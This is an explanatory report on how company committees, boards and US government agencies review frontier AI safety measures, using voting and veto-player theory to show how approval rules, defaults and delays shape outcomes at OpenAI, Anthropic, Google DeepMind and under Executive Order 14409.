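# How interagency and internal review shapes the adoption of frontier AI safety measures

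## Who reviews AI safety measures, and the terms used

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The companies that build these models, and the governments concerned about them, usually put safety decisions through review. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a committee of senior staff considers whether a new model is safe enough to release and advises the chief executive. In 2026, several U.S. federal departments and White House offices, each with its own mission and head, considered whether the government should get access to new models before release, and for how long. They were working out terms for all developers at once, whereas OpenAI's committee reviews one of its own company's models at a time.

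OpenAI describes its committee's procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Washington discussions ended in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### Rules, evaluations and restrictions

A safety measure is a binding rule, an evaluation or a restriction that people adopt to reduce harm from a frontier AI model.

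A rule sets out in advance what a developer must do. Some rules come from legislatures. OpenAI (2026) published a governance document to match new legal requirements, and named California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as their sources. The code is a way of showing compliance with the EU Act, not a separate law. Companies also bind themselves through a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards they trigger. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers extra steps.

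OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after concluding that its coming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cyber.

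An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the United States government's testing centre, which is part of NIST, had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Developers also run their own tests, and at release they describe the tests and the safeguards in a document called a system card.

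A restriction limits the training, access or release of a particular model, and it can apply before the model is finished. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it was preparing for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI sorts its precautions into three stages: research, internal use and external release.

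These measures tend to depend on one another. When an evaluation finds that a model has crossed a threshold, a rule requires a restriction. No such rule applied to the government centre's 40 evaluations. NIST refers in its announcement to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disliked a finding could leave its product unchanged.

### The reviewers

In internal review, a company's own committees, executives and board examine a model or a safety measure. In interagency review, several departments or agencies examine a proposed government measure before the government adopts it. A reviewer's power to block is not always a safeguard, because blocking has opposite effects in the two opening cases. If OpenAI's committee persuades the chief executive to hold a model back, the company has imposed a restriction. But if an agency blocks a plan for early government access, the models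 are released as before, without the evaluation the plan would have added.

Inside a company, three bodies matter most:

- The safety committee reads the test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group.
- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, takes the final decision on release at OpenAI.
- The board of directors oversees the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the company turned into an independent oversight committee under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, as it explained in its *Update on safety and security practices*.

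Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors.

On the government side the cast is larger:

- The United States testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as NIST's page now has it.
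- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's electronic-intelligence and code-breaking agency. Under the 2026 order its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for early government access.
- Several White House offices take part: the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the national security adviser, and the Office of Management and Budget, which also reviews agencies' draft regulations. In the autumn of 2026 Trump added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.
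- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

These bodies differ a good deal in influence. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Garance Burke reported that CAISSI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told her that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, even though the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

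### Who must agree, and who must only be heard

A measure that requires a reviewer's concurrence cannot proceed unless that reviewer agrees. Consultation means the decision-maker must ask for the reviewer's advice but may overrule it.

Executive Order 14409 contains clear examples of consultation. The NSA's director sets the level of cyber capability, measured by classified tests, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks, but none of them can block the decision.

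The order assigns the design of the early-access arrangement jointly to the Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Department of War) and CISA (on behalf of Homeland Security). It has no provision for two of them to proceed without the third. This can be read as requiring all three to agree, though the word "concurrence" does not appear in the text.

OpenAI's safety committee has no power of concurrence, and on a strict reading it lacks even a right to consultation. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee reviews every covered release, but the company's leadership can decide without the committee's participation, and the committee cannot "filibuster". Anthropic has gone further on one narrow point. Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports, according to the version history of Anthropic's safety framework (Anthropic,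 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a wider case. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to existing risk, but the board and the Trust must then both approve.

### Power on paper and power in practice

A formal veto is a written power to stop a decision. OpenAI's board has one because it may reverse the chief executive's decisions. The 2026 order does not give federal agencies a formal veto over releases, and its section on frontier models includes an explicit statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

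An effective veto is the ability to stop a decision in practice, whether or not any document grants it. The best-documented American example is from June 2026. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the new order into effect. The order gives Cairncross's office a consulting role and no authority over what the centre, a Commerce Department unit, publishes.

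The sources were anonymous, and a White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research and that Congress had been asking why since August. This supports the substance of the account, but not the part about Cairncross. The halt was not quite total, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, after the order took effect.

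Something similar may hold for releases. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but noted that it sets up classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. A company that expects trouble from security officials may delay a model that nobody has forbidden. The administration has also intervened directly. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It gives no legal basis for the suspension, which was a veto in practice but a formal one, from outside the order, only if a statute supported it.

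Inside OpenAI, a group could have formal power to block a launch but little practical power to do so, or the reverse. The board's committee can demand reports, but it depends largely on company leadership for its briefings on safety evaluations, and the board's veto has little effect if the board learns of a problem after the launch. The safety committee has no formal veto, but OpenAI records its recommendations, and employees may ask for a summary. A chief executive must therefore expect colleagues to find out about a decision to overrule the committee, and might prefer to wait instead.

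### When reviewers stall, bargain or disagree

The default outcome is what happens if the reviewers reach no decision, and it often matters more than anyone's vote. In the Washington case, the default favours release. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and the order gives the agencies no power to extend that period. A developer that never joins the arrangement sets its own timetable. OpenAI's framework favours withholding dangerous models, at least in principle. A model that has crossed the High threshold stays unreleased until the safeguards are sufficient. However, the chief executive alone can decide that they are, so the model can be released even if the safety committee says nothing.

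Dilution is the weakening of a measure during review so that others will accept it. The early-access window is a fair example. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the drafts and reports that a rejected version from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order has 30. Whether the cut did harm depends on how long a competent test takes, which nobody had established in public. The Congressional Research Service warned only that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

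Loosening a safety rule does not always dilute it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. It said that hurried testing produces worse results. That reason is plausible, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would give the same one, and readers cannot tell from the text of the rule which motive Anthropic had.

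Escalation is the referral of a disagreement to a higher decision-maker. At OpenAI, a disagreement goes from the safety committee to the chief executive, and then to the board if the directors choose to step in. The 2026 order designates no one to settle disputes among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. All three answer to the president, so a dispute their heads cannot resolve goes up through the White House staff, where the National Cyber Director and the science adviser already have their own views.

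### Four possible results

A review can end with a measure adopted, delayed, weakened or dropped, but some cases don't fit just one of these outcomes. Government access to models before release was weakened, from 90 days to 30, and then adopted. The agencies finished their detailed framework for it in August 2026, but the White House had still not published it when CBS News wrote *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) the following month, so outsiders could not check what developers had agreed to. The halt on the testing centre's reports began as a delay, to last while agencies carried out the order. Five months later the Associated Press found no sign of it ending, which makes it hard to tell whether the reports were delayed or dropped.

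None of the four results is good or bad in itself, because a review may improve a measure. For example, between the May draft and the signed order, the drafters added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. This brought in the department with the most experience testing unreleased models. In a smaller case in April 2026, readers pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research could mean a doubling in either researchers' productivity or the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic rewrote the passage to make clear that it meant the pace of progress.

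A reviewer may also be right to refuse a safety measure. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests of an agent booking a flight checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they missed serious mistakes along the way. An official would be right to reject such a test as proof of safety. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, gave a broader reason for refusal, arguing that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow deployment and hold back innovation. His objection is much stronger when a test finds nothing than when it finds a danger in time.

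## How approval rules block, weaken or delay a measure

An approval rule determines how many reviewers must agree before a decision takes effect. The same reviewers, with the same opinions, can release a dangerous model under one rule and hold it back under another. The rule also affects how much a proposer is willing to ask for and how long a decision takes. Most of the theory comes from studies of parliaments, school budgets and firms, and it applies to AI reviews only as far as its assumptions hold there.

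### How many reviewers must agree

Reviewers can approve a bad project or reject a good one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how these individual mistakes combine under different approval rules. In a hierarchy, a project moves up through the levels and goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one member can approve it alone. Sah and Stiglitz had compared two-member hierarchies and polyarchies in 1986. The 1988 paper added committees, which can require any number of approvals between those two extremes.

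Suppose each of *n* reviewers approves a project with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the rule requires at least *k* approvals. The project then goes ahead with probability

P(k, n) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. If all must approve, the formula reduces to p^n. If one approval is enough, it becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n.

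In an invented example, three reviewers each approve a harmful model release with probability 0.3 and a harmless one with probability 0.9.

| Rule (invented example) | Harmful releases that pass | Harmless releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 30% | 90% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 65.7% | 99.9% |
| Two out of three must approve | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 72.9% |

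Requiring unanimous approval stops nearly all the harmful releases, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the harmless ones. If one approval is enough, almost all releases pass, including most of the harmful ones. Requiring two approvals out of three stops more harmful releases than a single reviewer does and blocks fewer harmless ones.

The best approval rule depends on how common harmful releases are and how much damage they do. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation should require more approvals when it faces a worse mix of projects. Suppose one release in 20 is harmful. Requiring three approvals instead of two is then worthwhile only if a harmful release does at least 24 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. A model that could help someone shut down a power grid could plausibly do that much damage, but a chatbot that is slightly ruder than its predecessor probably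 would not.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three instead follow the same test report, and that report wrongly clears 30% of harmful models and rightly clears 90% of harmless ones, they will always agree. Under every rule in the table, 30% of harmful releases and 90% of harmless ones then pass, the same as with one reviewer, so requiring unanimity no longer helps.

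Partial dependence on a shared report also greatly weakens a unanimity rule. If the three approvers follow the report half the time and judge for themselves the other half, the rule lets through about 16% of harmful releases, six times the original figure. This is a realistic concern at OpenAI, where the board's committee relies largely on management's briefings and may repeat management's mistakes.

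A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will also check a release may check it less carefully. Sah and Stiglitz treat each reviewer's error rate as fixed but acknowledge that it may depend on how much the reviewer spends on gathering information. If all three reviewers check so loosely that each approves half of the harmful releases, requiring unanimous approval lets 12.5% of them through.

### Why vetoes protect the default

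If the same three reviewers assess a proposed safety rule instead of a model, with the same accuracy, each approves a useful rule with probability 0.9. A unanimity requirement would then block 27% of useful rules, or 47% with six such reviewers. Developers continue as they did before each time a rule is rejected.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body who must agree before a policy can change. In AI review, that is anyone with a power of concurrence. Tsebelis measures the room for change by the "winset", the set of proposals that can defeat the status quo. A proposal is in the winset only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can remove proposals from this set but cannot add any, so change becomes harder or stays equally hard. The winset also tends to shrink as the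 players' positions move further apart.

Tsebelis mostly refers to the status quo, but he notes that "default solution" is more accurate because a failure to agree does not always leave things as they were. An additional veto makes the default harder to change. This makes it harder to release a model that must stay unreleased until reviewers agree, but also harder to adopt a safety rule when developers may carry on until reviewers agree. Someone who wants more caution should therefore check the default before asking for more reviewers.

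Vetoes also protect safety rules already in force, since repealing one requires agreement too. Whether that is good depends on the rule. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) similarly argues that people should favor stability in a political system if they like the status quo and change if they don't. He calls this a tautology and is surprised how often people ignore it. In the introduction to *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) again declines to say which institutions are better.

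European law offers some evidence for the theory. For years, ministers in the European Union's Council decided by unanimity in practice, so each government had a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified-majority voting, under which a large enough majority could overrule the rest. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and governments completed the single market within five years. The case fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market already, which would have helped the legislation pass under any rule.

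People can get around a veto that does not cover every route to adopting a measure. When French President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that a right-wing majority had prepared, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills in Parliament, where he had no veto. Similarly, a safety committee that could block public launches would have little hold over a company that could offer the same model to thousands of customers as a "preview".

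Many reviewers are committees, and a committee with a veto may obstruct less than a single official with the same average views if its members disagree. Tsebelis represents the committee's spread of opinion by a circle of radius *r* around a central point. If the default lies at distance *d* from that point, every proposal that a majority would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of the point. For one person, *r* is zero, so the limit is *d*. When members disagree over several issues at once, *r* is usually larger, and a proposer has more chance of finding a combination that a majority will accept.

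### How a proposer waters down a measure

Reviewers usually respond to a text that someone else has written, which gives the writer power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model. It considers local budget votes in which an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a single figure that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fall-back budget applies. The worse the fall-back is for the voters, the more money the official can get them to approve. For example, residents may accept an extravagant new bridge if their old one is about to collapse, though they would refuse it if the old one were sound.

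The second invented example applies this to government testing. In it, the government does not currently review new models before release. The proposer wants a 90-day review, and a veto holder wants 15 days. Each prefers results closer to their own ideal. If they don't agree, there is still no review, which is 15 days from the veto holder's ideal. A 30-day review is equally far from it, so the veto holder will accept anything up to 30 days (Romer and Rosenthal also assume that someone who is indifferent votes yes). The proposer knows this and asks for 30. The 90 and 30 days match the real American case, but the positions here are invented and do not explain it.

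If there is a second veto holder whose ideal is 7 days and who accepts at most 14, the proposer asks for 14. Nobody casts a veto, so an outsider who sees only the final text sees a rule that everyone supported. The first veto holder benefits from the second, because 14 days is much closer to its ideal of 15 than the 30 days the proposer would otherwise have asked for. An official who wants a weaker measure may therefore have good reason to invite another department into the review.

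A third veto holder with an ideal of 10 days would change nothing, because that person accepts up to 20 and the veto holder with the lowest ideal already sets the limit at 14. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for cases like this, where a veto player whose position lies between those of the others has no effect on the result. Judging a review by the number of names on its distribution list can therefore mislead.

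Changing the default can have a larger effect than adding or removing a reviewer. The example in the next table again has one proposer, who wants 90 days, and one veto holder, who wants 15.

| Review period if they fail to agree (invented) | Longest review the veto holder accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
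| 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |

With a default of 120 days, the proposer gets everything it wants, even though the veto holder's power and opinion have not changed. Adding the second veto holder would not change this, since that person would also prefer 90 days to 120. The table also shows that with an existing review of 10 days, the proposer gets less than it would with no existing review, because the veto holder is already fairly content and has less reason to give way.

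Romer and Rosenthal used similar reasoning to criticise zero-base budgeting, in which a government programme must justify its whole budget afresh. If nobody wants the programme to end, the threat of a zero budget may help the agency that writes the proposal. They derived this effect but did not measure it. They identified a possible test in Oregon, where each school district's fall-back budget depended on a tax figure from 1916. They predicted that districts with low fall-back budgets would spend more, and in 1978 they were still developing the test.

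The model also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what reviewers will accept. If the proposer instead thinks the veto holder's ideal is equally likely to be 10 or 15 days, a request for 30 fails half the time. A request for 20 always passes and gets the proposer closer to 90 on average, so uncertainty weakens the measure further. A veto holder who wants 15 days can exploit this uncertainty by convincing the proposer that their ideal is 7.5, which leads the proposer to offer exactly 15.

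Later research also qualifies the model's assumption of a single vote. Rosenthal himself describes the model's structure as enormously restrictive in *The Setter Model* (2012). In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), Ali, Bernheim and colleagues let the agenda setter make a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. Under fairly broad conditions on voters' preferences, the setter then always gets her favourite policy, whatever the initial default.

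That result for legislatures probably doesn't apply well to reviewers with individual vetoes. In a legislature, a setter can put together a different majority at each step, whereas in the invented example a single person can refuse every step beyond 30 days. Once the 30-day rule is in place, it becomes the new default and neither side can change it, because the veto holder refuses anything longer and the proposer refuses anything shorter.

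### How reviews add up in time

Reviews cause delay even when every reviewer approves. In the third invented example, a model needs three reviews, which take 10, 20 and 30 days. They take 60 days in total if each starts when the previous one ends, but only 30 if all three start together. Adding a fourth review of 25 days would raise the sequential total to 85 days and leave the parallel total at 30.

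Reviewing in sequence saves work because a rejection makes the later reviews unnecessary. At the error rates in the first example, a harmful model goes through 1.4 reviews on average and a harmless one through 2.7, compared with three for every model when the reviews run in parallel. If most models are harmless, the saving is small. Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential decisions may reduce a project's value when competitors are active, as in a patent race.

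Frontier AI is such a race. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability and records which model leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A 30-day review takes up more than half of the median lead, and a 60-day review is longer than all of it.

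This comparison somewhat overstates the harm of delay. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only significant increases. Sometimes the new leader also comes from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 lost the top place to newer OpenAI models. And if every developer waits equally long, their release order stays the same. Delay hurts a developer most when its rivals skip the review, which can easily happen under a voluntary scheme.

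The default again determines whom a delay harms. If a model has to wait for its reviewers, a slow review holds up the developer's release. If the developer may release on day 14 regardless, a reviewer who needs 30 days can't report findings in time. A safety rule that spends 60 days in review can also come too late, because at the recent pace a new leading model will often be released before the rule is issued.

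### When reviewers talk, trade or change their minds

The theories explain disagreement among reviewers differently. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers share the same goals and differ only in how they judge the facts, while the models of Tsebelis and of Romer and Rosenthal assume that reviewers have different goals. Real AI reviews surely contain both kinds of disagreement, and outsiders often can't tell which they are seeing. For example, an official who objects to a 90-day window may doubt that testers need so long, or may care more about beating China. Better evidence could resolve the doubt about testing time but not the difference in priorities.

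Discussion can improve a review when the dispute is about facts. Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers tell one another only whether they approve. Suppose the three reviewers in the first example can meet, and that a reviewer who finds a real danger can prove it to the others, while a false alarm convinces nobody else. A harmful release then passes only if all three miss the danger, which happens 2.7% of the time under any of the rules. Requiring two approvals out of three would then stop as many harmful models as requiring unanimity, and would still pass 97.2% of the harmless ones.

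That case is optimistic, because some dangers are difficult to demonstrate and a meeting can lead junior reviewers to defer to a senior one, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Still, it suggests that a unanimity rule may partly substitute for reviewers showing one another their evidence.

Preferences can also change, for instance after an accident. Suppose the veto holder who wanted 7 days now wants 20, and so would accept up to 40. The agreed review rises from 14 days only to 30, because the other veto holder still wants 15 and would accept no more than 30. A proposer who persuades the most reluctant reviewer is still limited by the next most reluctant. Tsebelis describes a more extreme case, in which one of three veto players changes position and policy doesn't move.

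The remaining assumption is that reviewers make no side deals. Romer and Rosenthal explicitly exclude vote trading, but departments and executives routinely trade favours. Suppose the second veto holder has the original ideal of 7 days. A 30-day review is 23 days from that ideal and no review is 7 days from it, so this person would need compensation for the 16-day difference to agree. The proposer might offer a larger budget or a role in running the tests. But the proposer could also offer to drop a different safety measure, and someone who read only the 30-day rule would not know that the other measure had been considered.

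## Who decides on a release inside an AI company

The people who test a new model, advise on its safety and set its release date usually work for the same chief executive. The board can overrule that executive, but it relies mostly on the company's own staff to learn of decisions it might want to overrule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) divide this work differently, and the differences matter most when someone inside the company wants to stop a launch.

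### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff start with automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities. A low score helps to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Staff then look for other evidence, for example by asking experts to try to get the model to behave harmfully. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, the conclusion is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Test scores alone don't determine it, so whoever makes the judgment has considerable discretion.

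The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff, receives the evidence in two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, a company spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year veteran of OpenAI, chaired the group at the time and that its leadership rotated in one-year terms.

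It is less clear who now writes the reports. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI assigned testing, forecasting and reporting to a dedicated Preparedness team. The company dissolved that team in August 2026 and passed its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. If the summary is right, it matters which groups took over the work, because testers have a harder job when their manager is also responsible for launching the model.

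The chief executive or a designee then accepts or rejects the group's advice. This process comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Roth pointed out in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that when the company formed the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. When OpenAI made the committee independent four months later, The Verge's Jay Peters reported that it could delay a launch over safety concerns and that its members were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

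The committee's strongest powers came from two state governments. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose the plan. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Their main terms on safety were these:

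- The committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
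- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

These terms give the committee a formal veto but do not require its concurrence, so a launch goes ahead if its members are busy, unsure or badly informed. The terms also left a large overlap between the two boards. They required only two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange that.

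Under European law, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its directors also oversee the models' risks for EU purposes. The subsidiary's board could in principle keep a model out of Europe, but it would probably find this difficult if the parent company had already launched the model in America.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. The company's experts first draft a Risk Report on what the models can do, which safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining danger. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment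 is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

As written, the policy appears to give the officer a veto. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, and the policy has no procedure for the chief executive to proceed alone. It also has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. He would be harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he also has a large personal stake in the company.

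Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy explicitly separates these reports from individual launches, so a model's release does not have to wait for one. If the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and a system card can meet this requirement. For an especially risky model that only its own staff use, it must publish within 30 days of recognising the risk. In the next full report, it must assess whether such internal decisions still seem reasonable.

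The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after management has approved it. They receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback, so they can see where colleagues objected. The exception is when Anthropic argues that its model adds little to existing danger. According to GovAI, partial reliance on this marginal-risk argument triggers approval by the board and the Trust. Under version 3.4 of the policy, however, partial reliance only obliges Anthropic to include more analysis, and the two bodies must approve the report only if the argument plays "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about interpreting the policy, so management can probably decide whether it needs the board's approval.

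The Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange one only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so the directors may finish their own review first. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the directors' review.

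Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mostly by choosing its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains the Trust as an addition to the company's status as a public benefit corporation. That status allows directors to put the public ahead of profit in some decisions, and the Trust selects directors who might be willing to do so.

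NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace them with others who would. That could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The threat might still influence a chief executive who expects to need the directors' support next year.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

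Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a record $81 billion offering, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. After the listing, the Trust kept its majority of board seats, and the seven founders gained 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They hold those votes in a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four founders can therefore outvote all the public investors combined, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three other founders to do so.

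The founders' real share of the vote is higher than 50.1% because they also own ordinary Class A shares. The holdings listed for them in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. But none of these votes can remove a director the Trust has elected.

The filing also describes a new safety and risk committee of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. Her membership slightly weakens the board's independence, though she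 can't choose the directors who fill the Trust's seats.

A listed company also faces more pressure from its share price. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, which should make it harder for them to complain later that a safety delay surprised them. It is unclear whether the warning will make executives care less about the price.

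Anthropic may also have first used a stricter part of the policy around the time of its listing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by an editor, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before trading began. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic would now need an outside review of any Risk Report it redacts heavily.

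### Google DeepMind

Of the three companies, only Google describes a committee as the body that approves a release. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Other forums review the products that Google builds with the models, so a model that passes its own review can still need another before it appears in a product such as a search engine.

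Several councils advise Google DeepMind. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against Google's AI principles, according to the laboratory's *Responsibility & Safety*. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a separate council on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers from Google and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

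Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets its own capability thresholds for the most dangerous abilities. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before the company deploys the model broadly. The body therefore has a power of concurrence, and the default is not to deploy broadly.

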